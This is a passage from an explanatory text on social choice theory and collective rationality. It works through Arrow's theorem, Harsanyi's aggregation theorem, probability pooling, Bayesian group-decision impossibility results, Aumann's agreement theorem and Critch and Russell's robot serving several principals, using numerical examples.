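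The next part shrinks the coalition, and the committee's cyclic rankings turn out to be exactly the profile it needs. Suppose that Ines and Jonas together are decisive. Both prefer 30 to 40, so the committee does too. It must also compare 20 with 40, and there are two possibilities:

- The committee prefers 20 to 40. Only Ines has that preference, so she has got her way against everyone else, and by the argument above she is decisive on her own.
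- The committee likes 40 at least as much as 20. Since it prefers 30 to 40, transitivity requires it to prefer 30 to 20. Only Jonas has that preference, so he is decisive on his own.

In a larger group, the same argument shows that when any decisive coalition of two or more people is split into two parts, one part is also decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single person, whose strict preferences always prevail.

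A dictator in this formal sense need not control anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a committee of three that includes Zelig, who has no opinions of his own and adopts those of whoever sits nearest. Under majority voting Zelig always wins because at least one other member always agrees with him, so he counts as a dictator even though he only follows. This is possible only because the example excludes combinations of preferences in which both other members disagree with him. Under universal domain, which allows every combination, a dictator prevails even when everyone else disagrees, and this is much closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

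The theorem concerns rules that must handle every possible set of rankings and may use nothing but rankings, so the political scientist William Riker went too far in taking it to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Weakening the transitivity requirement slightly helps very little, since it mostly admits oligarchies in which each oligarch has a veto. Two more promising approaches are to rely on a pattern in what the members want and to use information about how strongly they want it.

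### Preferences along a line

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority cycles disappear if preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line so that each member has a favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it in either direction. Ines and Jonas have single-peaked preferences over emissions limits, but Karim does not, because he likes both extremes better than the middle.

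Reordering the limits along the line wouldn't make the committee's preferences single-peaked. With single-peaked preferences, nobody ranks the middle of three options last. Each limit is some member's last choice, so whichever one goes in the middle, someone ranks it last. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem*, recommends checking this as an exercise.

Suppose instead that five members have single-peaked preferences and their favourite limits are 20, 25, 30, 40 and 50. The median favourite, 30, beats every other limit. The members who favour 20, 25 and 30 all vote for it over anything higher, and those who favour 30, 40 and 50 all vote for it over anything lower. When an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, majority voting satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions, and a chair cannot change the winner by reordering the votes.

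Single-peakedness is plausible for a tax rate or an emissions limit, but it fails for many other decisions. Suppose that the committee also has $90 million of permit revenue to divide, and each member cares only about the share that goes to his or her own country:

| | Ines's country | Jonas's country | Karim's country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | $60 million | $30 million | $0 |
| Plan B | $0 | $60 million | $30 million |
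| Plan C | $30 million | $0 | $60 million |

Jonas and Karim prefer B to A, Ines and Karim prefer C to B, and Ines and Jonas prefer A to C, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Arrow accepted that a rule for selfish people need not handle unselfish preferences, but ruling those out doesn't prevent a cycle here. To prevent one, the members' preferences must be restricted in the right way, and knowing in advance what they will want is not enough.

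Discussion may help by leading members to see a problem in terms of the same dimension, even if they disagree about where on it the group should be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, data from deliberative polls, which record participants' preferences before and after group discussion, are consistent with this effect, but researchers need more evidence. If Karim came to think of the limit purely as a trade-off between cost and safety, he might start to prefer 30 to 20, and the cycle would vanish. A debate about who pays would be much less likely to lead members to a single shared dimension.

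### How strongly members care

A ranking omits how strongly a member prefers one option to another. Suppose two people would each gain 1 unit of utility from a loose limit and a third would lose 10. A majority vote selects the loose limit, although it lowers total utility by 8. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey proved that the way to maximize total utility in a choice between two options is to weight each vote by the voter's stake, meaning the difference in utility that the decision makes to her. In this example the weights are 1, 1 and 10, so the strict limit wins.

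If utilities are comparable between people, a group can add them up for each option and rank the options by their totals. This ranking can't be cyclic, because it follows the numerical order of the totals. It also respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. Arrow deliberately excluded comparisons of utility between people because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. In his view, there was no way to determine how strong Jonas's preference must be to outweigh Ines's opposite preference.

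Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds if the rule receives everyone's utilities but they cannot be compared between people. If the zero and unit of each person's scale are arbitrary, a gain of 10 for one person and a loss of 1 for another could equally be written as a gain of 1 and a loss of 10, so the utilities give the rule no more usable information than rankings would.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

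The economist John Harsanyi approached the problem from a different direction in 1955. He assumed that the group already has coherent preferences, and asked how they must relate to its members' preferences. His aggregation theorem has three premises, which concern lotteries over outcomes whose probabilities everyone accepts:

- Each member's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, so a utility function Uᵢ represents them.
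- The group's preferences also satisfy these axioms, so a utility function W represents them.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

Under these premises, the group's utility for any outcome x must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

W(x) = a₁U₁(x) + a₂U₂(x) + … + aₙUₙ(x) + b

The weights aᵢ and the constant b are the same for every outcome. If the group must also prefer one lottery to another whenever at least one member does and no member has the opposite preference, the weights can all be positive.

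A group of two shows why the sum is unavoidable. Nadia wants a strict limit and Tomas a loose one, and both would accept a compromise. Each thinks that a breakdown of the talks would be exactly as bad as the other's favourite limit:

| | Nadia's utility | Tomas's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limit | 1 | 0 |
| Loose limit | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Breakdown | 0 | 0 |

Compare two lotteries. One gives a 50% chance of the compromise and a 50% chance of breakdown. The other gives a 35% chance of the strict limit, a 30% chance of the loose limit and a 35% chance of breakdown. Nadia's expected utility is 0.35 in both and Tomas's is 0.3 in both, so each is indifferent, and the group must be too. If the group's utility for breakdown is set at 0, this means:

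0.5 × W(compromise) = 0.35 × W(strict) + 0.3 × W(loose)

W(compromise) = 0.7 × W(strict) + 0.6 × W(loose)

The group's utility for the compromise is therefore 0.7 times Nadia's weight plus 0.6 times Tomas's. Nadia's weight is the group's utility for the strict limit, and Tomas's is its utility for the loose one. If both weights are 1, the compromise scores 1.3 and each limit scores 1, so the group prefers the compromise. If Nadia's weight is 3 and Tomas's is 1, the compromise scores 2.7 and the strict limit scores 3, so the group prefers the strict limit. The compromise beats the strict limit only if Nadia's weight is less than twice Tomas's.

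The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that a group's preferences over lotteries are coherent. It also assumes that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, and it shows what form the group's preferences must then take. Because it applies to one fixed set of individual preferences, it doesn't specify how to change the weights when members change their minds.

### Whose weights, and what the sum measures

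The theorem doesn't determine the weights either. The unit of Tomas's utility scale is arbitrary, so multiplying all his utilities by ten and dividing his weight by ten leaves the group's preferences unchanged. Giving each person a weight of 1 therefore means nothing until someone has fixed the units.

One convention, which the table above follows, gives every member's best option a utility of 1 and her worst option 0. This gives the same weight to someone who is mildly interested in the outcome and someone whose home will flood. It also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because adding an option that one person finds terrible shrinks the utility differences between her other options.

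John Broome draws a different lesson, which the philosopher Jake Nebel summarizes in a comment on Harsanyi's theorem. People often judge that a benefit to one person counts for more than a different benefit to another. Broome thinks that making such a judgement is already a way of comparing their well-being, so the theorem itself provides the basis for comparisons. Nebel points out that this works only if such comparisons are possible. Broome's approach also makes the weights depend on ethical judgement, so members who judge differently will need another way to agree on them.

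A group must also decide whose utilities to include. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes proposals to build AI systems that act on society's aggregate views, arguing that society has no single aggregate view. Before a system can aggregate views, its designers must choose whose views to include, how to measure them, and how to combine them. Baum considers future generations, who could vastly outnumber the living. An emissions assembly must either leave them out of its sum, which gives them a weight of zero, or guess at their utilities.

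Peter Diamond's objection from 1967 concerns fairness. Suppose Nadia and Tomas both need a kidney transplant, there is only one kidney, and the group is indifferent about who gets it. If each option has a group utility of 1, a coin toss between them has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so the group must also be indifferent between tossing the coin and simply choosing either patient. Yet many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a chance. A group that agrees violates the axioms of expected utility, seemingly for a good reason.

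Harsanyi's defenders can reply that receiving the kidney after a fair toss is a different outcome from receiving it by decree, so the group can prefer the toss without breaking the axioms. But if Nadia and Tomas care only about who gets the kidney, each is indifferent between the fair and unfair versions of the same result. The group would then have a preference where all its members are indifferent, which breaks Harsanyi's third premise. The reply succeeds only if the members themselves value fairness. Otherwise the group has to give up either its preference for fairness or one of the premises.

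Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that the sum of utilities may not measure welfare. The utilities in the theorem come from people's choices among lotteries, so they reflect attitudes to risk as well as how well off people are. Suppose that the utility inferred from each person's choices is the square root of her welfare. One policy gives two people 36 units of welfare each, and another gives one of them 100 and the other nothing. With equal weights, the first policy has the higher total utility, 6 + 6 = 12 against 10 + 0 = 10, but the second has the higher total welfare, 100 against 72.

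This is a serious problem for using the theorem to prove utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize total welfare. It is only a minor problem for the theorem as an account of coherent group preferences, because the group still behaves as if it maximized a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Diamond's objection matters more for group agency, since it challenges the requirement that a group's preferences satisfy expected utility theory.

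### Groups that decline to rank

A group could also prefer one option to another only if every member does. Its preferences would then be transitive but usually incomplete, because it would not rank options on which its members disagree. Ines, Jonas and Karim do not all agree on how to rank any two of the three limits, so their committee would have no preference among the limits.

Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, considers groups with at least three options whose collective preferences must be transitive but may be incomplete. He shows that unanimity is the only rule for combining members' preferences that satisfies independence, respects unanimous preferences, treats all members alike, and works for every possible profile.

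Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rational preferences can leave some options unranked. They need only be Suzumura consistent, which rules out any cycle of preferences that contains at least one strict preference. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes a committee that meets this standard. One member prefers pepperoni pizza, the other prefers mushroom, and the committee changes its order only if neither objects, so it keeps whichever of the two it already has.

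Wentworth's committee is not indifferent between pepperoni and mushroom. An indifferent committee would swap either topping for the other if somebody added a dollar. Wentworth's committee refuses both swaps if a dollar isn't enough to make up for losing a favourite topping.

The chair also can't take money from such a committee by leading it through a series of changes back to where it started. Each member vetoes any change that would lower their own utility, so no series of approved changes can leave anyone worse off. Returning to the original pizza with less money would leave everyone worse off. The drawback is that the outcome depends on where the committee starts. A committee that needs unanimity to change an emissions limit of 40 will keep it as long as one member likes 40 best.

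Wentworth also argues for the converse, that any preferences over a finite number of options that contain no cycles can be represented as those of a committee that requires unanimity, though the committee may need many members. He applies this to financial markets, in which traders exchange goods only when both sides agree. Two markets with the same prices may behave differently because their wealth is distributed differently, and a market has no preference between the two distributions. On this view, a market can avoid wasting resources without having a utility function of its own.

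### Bargaining toward a complete ranking

Wentworth later changed his mind, persuaded by the AI researcher Nate Soares. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that members of such a committee can often gain by agreeing to fill the gaps in its preferences. In their example, John and David have to share a pizza, and their utilities for three of the toppings are:

| | David | John |
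|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either, so as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and the other two. No utility function for the pair can represent this pattern. If "no preference" meant equal utility, mushroom and pepperoni would each have the same utility as anchovy, and therefore the same utility as each other, but both people prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

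The gaps can leave the pair worse off. John refuses to trade mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to trade anchovy for pepperoni. They could instead agree beforehand that John will allow the first trade and David the second. Their joint preferences would then be complete, ranking pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

Whether both gain depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they will have mushroom and receive an offer of anchovy, and an 80% chance that they will have anchovy and receive an offer of pepperoni. If both always give way, David's expected utility falls from 2.6 to 2.2, so he won't sign. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomize the contract. John always gives way, and a random draw made at the signing obliges David to give way with a probability of only 25%:

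| | No contract | Randomized contract |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of mushroom | 20% | 0% |
| Chance of anchovy | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of pepperoni | 0% | 20% |
| David's expected utility | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| John's expected utility | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The contract only moves probability from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer. The chance of anchovy, on which they disagree, stays the same. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that members have an incentive to keep making such contracts until the group behaves like a single utility maximizer. They present the argument as an intuitive sketch and acknowledge that bargaining could break down.

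In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that it considers only agents who compare each offer with what they have now. An agent with incomplete preferences could plan ahead and avoid any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one. It would trade mushroom for anchovy if it knew that an offer of pepperoni would follow. Wentworth replied that real agents often don't know which offers are coming. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) strengthened Thornley's objection by proving that a similar rule prevents such losses even under uncertainty, and that an agent can follow it without ever completing its preferences.

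These replies work better for a single mind than for a committee. Suppose John accepts anchovy because he expects to trade it for pepperoni. Once they have the anchovy, David would rather keep it and can veto the second trade. Unless David has made a promise that John can enforce, John has good reason to refuse the first trade. Separate members may therefore need a contract to do what a single agent could do with just a plan. But that contract could be limited to this sequence of trades, so a committee can avoid all such losses without having a complete ranking.

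Wentworth and Lorell also assume that John and David assign the same probabilities to future offers. If David expects pepperoni to be offered much more often than John does, there may be no probability of giving way that both find attractive. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance between John and David might restore a deal.

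## Combining members' probabilities with their preferences

Harsanyi's theorem and the pizza contract both assume that people agree about the relevant probabilities. The delegates in an emissions assembly are unlikely to. Some think the climate is very sensitive to carbon dioxide and others doubt it. Their preferences among limits depend on these beliefs as well as on their goals. The assembly could combine its members' probabilities, combine their utilities, and then choose the limit with the highest expected utility. Each step is manageable by itself, but a group that takes all three may reject an option that every member prefers.

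### Two ways to pool opinions

Opinion pooling means combining the members' probabilities into one collective probability. The most familiar method, linear pooling, takes a weighted average. If Pᵢ(A) is member *i*'s probability for an event A, the group's probability is:

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the members' probabilities. The weights stay the same for every event, none is negative, and they sum to 1. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, give the example of three climate experts whose probabilities for more than one degree of warming in the next 20 years are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, the panel's probability is 0.5. If the panel trusts the first expert most and gives her a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, its probability is 0.42.

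Linear pooling satisfies a version of issuewise independence, because the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. This condition led to contradictions among yes-or-no judgments, but averages of probabilities always obey the rules of probability. Work by Aczél, Wagner and McConway in the early 1980s showed that, when there are more than two possibilities, linear pooling is the only method that satisfies independence and adopts the members' probabilities whenever they all agree. Because of independence, the panel's chair can't change the group's probability of snow by adding a question about hail.

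Linear pooling can also create connections that no member believes in. Suppose one expert gives a probability of 0.2 to high climate sensitivity and 0.2 to a recession next year, another gives 0.8 to each, and both consider the two independent. Their probabilities for both happening are 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which average 0.34. The panel gives each event a probability of 0.5, so it would give the pair only 0.25 if it considered them independent. At 0.34, it is treating a recession as evidence for high climate sensitivity. Dietrich and List note that a much wider class of pooling rules has this fault for some events, but they doubt that a group must preserve every shared belief that two events are independent, since some cases of independence may be accidental.

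Geometric pooling multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. It starts from the separate possibilities, each of which settles every question on the agenda, and gives a possibility ω this probability:

P(ω) = c × P₁(ω)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(ω)^wₙ

The weights again sum to 1, and the number *c* makes the results for all the possibilities sum to 1.

### Before or after the evidence

The two methods differ in how they respond to news. Suppose Vera gives a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that the climate is very sensitive, and Omar gives it 0.8. A new measurement then gives a result that is nine times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds by nine. Vera's odds rise from 0.25 to 2.25, and Omar's from 4 to 36. With equal weights, the pair's probabilities are as follows:

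| | Linear pooling | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Before the measurement | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Vera and Omar update, then pool | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Vera and Omar pool, then update | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If Vera and Omar update first, their probabilities become 0.69 and 0.97, which average to 0.83. If they average first, they get 0.5, and updating on the evidence raises it to 0.90. An official who has the measurement could therefore choose between these two results by releasing the measurement before or after they average, much as a chair could exploit the timing of a vote on yes-or-no questions.

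Geometric pooling removes this opportunity. With two possibilities and equal weights, it takes the geometric mean of the members' odds, which is √(0.25 × 4) = 1 before the measurement and √(2.25 × 36) = 9 afterwards. The pair's odds therefore rise ninefold, as Bayes' rule requires. More generally, evidence multiplies every member's probability for ω by the same factor L(ω), apart from the rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Pooling turns this factor into L(ω)^w₁ × … × L(ω)^wₙ, which equals L(ω) because the weights sum to 1, so the group counts the evidence exactly once.

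In return, geometric pooling gives up independence between events, so the group's probability for one event can depend on the members' probabilities for others. Suppose the possibilities are low, medium and high warming, and Vera and Omar both give high warming a probability of 0.5. If each gives 0.25 to low and 0.25 to medium, the pool also gives high warming 0.5. But if Vera gives 0.4 to low and 0.1 to medium while Omar does the reverse, the geometric means are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. Rescaling these to sum to 1 raises the pair's probability for high warming to 0.56, although both still give it 0.5. The result also depends on how finely the agenda divides the possibilities. If the agenda contained only "high" and "not high", the pool would give high warming 0.5 in both cases.

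Zero probabilities cause another difficulty. A member whose opinion has any weight can rule out a possibility by giving it zero probability, and if the members together rule out every possibility, the formula has no answer. Dietrich and List therefore apply it only to members who give every possibility a probability above zero.

A veto does no harm if the member knows the possibility is false. Suppose someone rolls a fair die, and Vera learns only that the number is even while Omar learns only that it is above 3. The equal-weight geometric pool gives 4 and 6 a probability of one half each, which is what either would believe after hearing the other's evidence. The linear pool leaves a combined probability of one third on 2 and 5, even though Omar knows the number isn't 2 and Vera knows it isn't 5. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, connect geometric pooling to the assumption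 that the members began with the same probabilities, as Vera and Omar did.

When the agenda leaves the members' evidence out, neither method may be right. Suppose Vera and Omar each start with a probability of 0.1 for high sensitivity, and then privately see different measurements that each favour it nine to one. Both now give it 0.5, so both methods return 0.5. Yet a scientist who saw the two measurements would multiply the initial odds of 1 to 9 by nine twice and reach 0.9. Dietrich and List recommend multiplicative pooling here, which multiplies the members' probabilities and divides by their shared starting probability *p* often enough to count it only once:

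P(ω) = c × P₁(ω) × … × Pₙ(ω) / p(ω)ⁿ⁻¹

This formula would wrongly count the evidence twice if both had seen the same measurement. Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling may be fair to the members but doesn't use their information well. They recommend geometric pooling for members with the same information and multiplicative pooling for members whose information is entirely separate. Most assemblies fall between these two cases, because everyone has read some of the reports and only a few members have seen the others.

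### A duel that both men want

Suppose a group has settled on a pooling method and on weights for its members' utilities. It can still run into trouble when it puts beliefs and utilities together, as in an example from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, but either can back out. The loser will die. Their utilities are:

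| | First man | Second man | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man wins | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| No duel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second man wins | −5 | 1 | −4 |

Each man is 85% sure that he will win, so each has an expected utility of 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10 from fighting. Both prefer the duel to no duel, so by the Pareto condition the pair should prefer it too.

If the pair's utility is the sum of the two men's utilities, the pair must reject the duel, even though both men want it. The sum is −4 whoever wins, so its expected value is −4 whatever probability the pair gives to the first man winning. The men can both want the duel only because their beliefs conflict. The first must think his chance of winning is above five in six, and the second must think the first man's chance is below one in six. An assembly could face the same choice if two blocs of countries both voted to end a treaty because each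 was sure of winning the trade war that would follow.

### Two impossibility theorems

One might hope to avoid the conflict with better weights or a better pooling method. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that this is impossible for a group that meets these conditions:

- The group chooses by maximizing expected utility.
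- Its probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its utilities only on the members' utilities.
- If all the members have the same probabilities, the group adopts them.
- The group's choice is always Pareto optimal, so no other option would be better for one member, by that member's own beliefs and utilities, without being worse for someone else.

Under these conditions, the group's probabilities must always be those of one fixed member, a dictator over beliefs.

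The duel partly shows why compromise fails. If the pair gives each man a 50% chance of winning, the duel has a negative expected utility for any positive weights on their utilities. If the pair adopts the first man's belief that he has an 85% chance of winning, the duel's expected utility is 0.10 times his weight minus 4.10 times the other man's, so the pair favours the duel only if his weight is more than 41 times the other's. If each man is only 84% sure of winning, both still want to fight, but the ratio must exceed 101. The required ratio grows without limit as their confidence falls toward five in six, so no fixed ratio works for every pair of beliefs that makes both men want to fight.

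Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached an even stronger conclusion without assuming that the group combines beliefs and utilities separately. For a group of two, his premises are:

- Each member satisfies Savage's axioms and so maximizes expected utility. An outcome's utility doesn't depend on the state of the world in which it occurs.
- The group satisfies the same axioms.
- The members have different probabilities, and neither's utilities are just the other's on a different scale, even one turned upside down.
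- The group satisfies the Pareto condition.

Under these premises, one member must be a dictator over both beliefs and utilities. Mongin also considers a stronger Pareto condition, under which the group must prefer one option to another if at least one member does and nobody has the opposite preference. Even a dictatorship can violate this condition, because the dictator may be indifferent between two options when the other member isn't, so no rational group preference satisfies it. For larger groups, the theorem requires a stronger assumption about diversity, which rules out, for example, a member whose probabilities are an average of two others'.

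The duel also shows how the proof works. Because the group respects its members' shared preferences over uncertain options, its expected utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. With weights a₁ and a₂ and a utility of 0 for no duel, every state *s* and outcome *x* must satisfy:

p(s) × u(x) = a₁ × p₁(s) × u₁(x) + a₂ × p₂(s) × u₂(x)

Here *p* and *u* are the group's probability and utility. Suppose both weights are 1. In the state where the first man is stronger, the right-hand side for the outcome "the first man wins" is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10. In the state where the second man is stronger, the first man could still win by a lucky shot, but the right-hand side for that outcome is 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × (−5) = −4.10. The group would therefore have to count the same outcome as a gain in one state and a loss in the other, which no single utility function allows. The difficulty disappears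 only if the men have the same beliefs, their utilities are the same up to scale, or one of them has a weight of zero.

A group could accept that its utilities depend on the state. Mongin's later work, *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, shows that a weighted sum then satisfies all the Pareto conditions without a dictator. But Mongin doubts that this is a real solution, because if utilities may vary freely between states, the group's preferences no longer reveal what it believes. An observer who sees the group insure heavily against floods can't tell whether it thinks floods are likely or thinks money matters more when they occur. Mongin also considers a stricter theory that uses hypothetical choices to determine the probabilities, and finds that forms of dictatorship return within some sets of states.

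### Which agreements should a group respect?

Many economists conclude that the Pareto condition is too strong. Gilboa and colleagues call the two men's agreement a spurious unanimity, a term they take from Mongin, because it arises only because the men's disagreements about values and facts cancel out. They claim that this agreement gives society no reason to favour the duel, but not that the duel shouldn't take place.

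Gilboa and colleagues propose that the group must share its members' unanimous indifference between options only when the members agree on the probabilities of the options' outcomes. This restricted Pareto condition doesn't apply to the duel. They prove that if the members and the group all maximize expected utility, the condition holds exactly when the group's probabilities are a linear combination of the members' probabilities and its utilities are a linear combination of their utilities. The proof starts with an event to which every member gives a probability of one half. All the members are indifferent between receiving a prize if the event happens and receiving the same prize if it doesn't, so the group must be indifferent too, and must also give the event a probability of one half. The proof then extends this reasoning to all events.

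Their theorem permits rational group preferences without a dictator, though it doesn't guarantee them, since a combination that gives one member all the weight also satisfies the condition. Its main weakness is that linear pooling doesn't fit with Bayes' rule. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, illustrates this with a version of the duel in which the second man may have a better weapon. He is also reckless, with a utility of 0 for losing and 1 for winning. The men's probabilities are:

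| | First man is stronger | Second man is stronger | Second man has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second man | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Linear pool | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

If the pair averages the men's utilities, a win for the first man is worth 0.5 and a win for the second is worth −2. The duel's expected utility is therefore −0.75, and the pair rejects it, although each man still prefers to fight. Then everyone learns that the second man has no better weapon. If the pair updates its pooled probabilities, the duel's expected utility rises to about 0.08, so the pair should now favour it. If each man updates his own probabilities and they pool again, it rises only to about −0.19, and the pair should still reject the duel. With geometric pooling, the expected utility is about 0.01 whether the updating comes before or after the pooling.

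Dietrich proves that a group can be rational in the full orthodox sense, maximizing expected utility and updating by Bayes' rule. He requires the group's preferences to change continuously with its members' preferences, and to respect unanimous indifference when all the members agree on every probability. If the members' utilities stay fixed and there aren't exactly two possible states, the only rules that meet these requirements combine utilities linearly and beliefs geometrically. This is perhaps the best formal evidence that a group with conflicting beliefs can be a rational agent. But members of a real group hardly ever agree on every probability, so the condition that ties the group to its members' wishes seldom applies directly.

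Dietrich chooses such a weak condition because members may agree on every probability that bears on a decision, but for conflicting reasons. In his example, everyone wants the United Kingdom to stay in the European Union because they all think that leaving would harm the economy. Some believe that government advisers predicted harm and are truthful, while others believe that the advisers denied any harm and are mistaken. The restricted Pareto condition respects this agreement, even though the agreement rests on contradictory beliefs about the advisers.

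Private information causes a related problem. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the restricted condition can require a group to follow a preference that every member would abandon after sharing what they know. In the die example, suppose Vera knows that the number is even and Omar knows that it is above 3, so each gives "4 or 6" a probability of two thirds. They can jointly take either a bet that pays each of them $10 if the number is 4 or 6, or one that pays each of them $25 otherwise. If they care only about expected winnings, both prefer the second bet, at about $8.33 against $6.67. Because they agree on all the relevant probabilities, a rule that respects such agreements selects the second bet, even though their combined evidence shows that the number must be 4 or 6 and the bet will lose.

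Another proposal, in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013), is to count a unanimous preference only if some single set of beliefs could justify it for every member. The paper argues that a trade based on different tastes is unobjectionable, because tastes can't be wrong, whereas a trade based on incompatible beliefs may show that someone is mistaken. The duel fails this test because no single probability is both above five in six and below one in six. The joint bet on the die passes because both people already share the belief that justifies it. The test can detect that members' beliefs conflict, but it can't detect that they lack information.

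Relaxing the group's standards of rationality doesn't help much either. Chambers and Hayashi showed in 2006, according to Dietrich, that the full Pareto condition conflicts with complete and transitive group preferences if these also satisfy either one of two other Savage axioms. A group whose members have conflicting beliefs must therefore override some unanimous preferences, accept quite serious gaps or irregularities in its own preferences, or try to bring its members' beliefs together first.

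### Can members agree to disagree?

Shared evidence often narrows a disagreement. Suppose Vera gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.2 and Omar gives it 0.8. A result that is nine times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false reduces the gap between them from 0.60 to 0.28, and a second, independent result of the same strength reduces it to 0.04. The gap narrows because neither began at 0 or 1 and both agree on how strongly each result supports the hypothesis. If Omar trusted the laboratory and Vera thought it dishonest, the same results could drive them further apart.

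The economist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then these posteriors are equal, even if the two never show each other their evidence. A person's prior is her probability before she receives her own evidence, and her posterior is her probability afterwards. Two people have common knowledge of something if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

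Two people can reach this point by exchanging only probabilities, as in the die example. Suppose the number is 4, and Vera and Omar want to know whether it is 4 or 5. Each knows what kind of information the other received, but not its content.

1. Vera knows that the number is 2, 4 or 6, so she announces a probability of one third. Omar learns nothing from this, because she would have said the same if the number were odd.
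2. Omar knows that the number is 4, 5 or 6, so he announces two thirds. If the number were 3 or less, he would have said zero, so Vera now knows that it is 4 or 6.
3. Vera announces one half. If her number were odd, she would now be certain that it was 5, so Omar can infer that it is even.
4. Omar also knows now that the number is 4 or 6, and he announces one half.

At step 2, Vera and Omar have told each other their probabilities, which differ. The disagreement can't last, because each announcement carries information. They end up agreeing without ever saying "even" or "above 3".

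If the duellists shared a prior and reasoned in this way, each would ask himself what the other must know to be so confident. Once each man's probability was common knowledge, both would assign the same chance to a win by the first, and at least one of them would no longer want to duel.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. Both people must know what their common prior is, know that the other knows it, and so on. They must also have common knowledge that each updates by Bayes' rule, learns only true things, and always knows what he or she knows. A delegate who suspects a colleague of wishful thinking has good reason not to move toward the colleague's opinion. The rules of probability also don't require two people to start with the same prior, so subjective Bayesians allow two delegates to share all their evidence, reason perfectly, and still disagree.

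### A machine with two masters

The AI researcher Andrew Critch studied what a machine should do for people who continue to disagree. He derived the main result in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) and developed it with Stuart Russell. The machine's principals, the people it acts for, choose its policy before it starts. They look for one that is Pareto optimal when each judges it by their own beliefs and utilities.

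In the main example of *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), Alice and Bob have a robot that will either give a whole cake to one of them or split it in half. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

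No robot with fixed weights on Alice's and Bob's utilities would follow this policy. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives Alice all of it if her weight is above two thirds, gives Bob all of it if her weight is below one third, and splits it if her weight is between these values. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of these options tie, but Critch and Russell show that the ties don't help, so at least one person always expects less than 27.

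They prove that a policy is Pareto optimal only if the robot adjusts the weights as it goes along. For two principals with initial weights w₁ and w₂, it works like this:

1. The robot observes something, *o*, and multiplies each principal's initial weight by the probability that the principal's beliefs gave to *o*.
2. For each available action *a*, it uses each principal's own beliefs to estimate that principal's expected utility.
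3. It chooses an action that maximizes the weighted sum:

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o, a]

Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each, and the cake turns out to be red. Alice gave this a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1, so their weights become 0.45 and 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling to sum to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3. The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule, as if the robot were working out whose beliefs are correct. If Alice and Bob also gave a second observation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their weights would become about 0.988 and 0.012. If they had the same beliefs, no observation would shift the weights, and the robot would maximize Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

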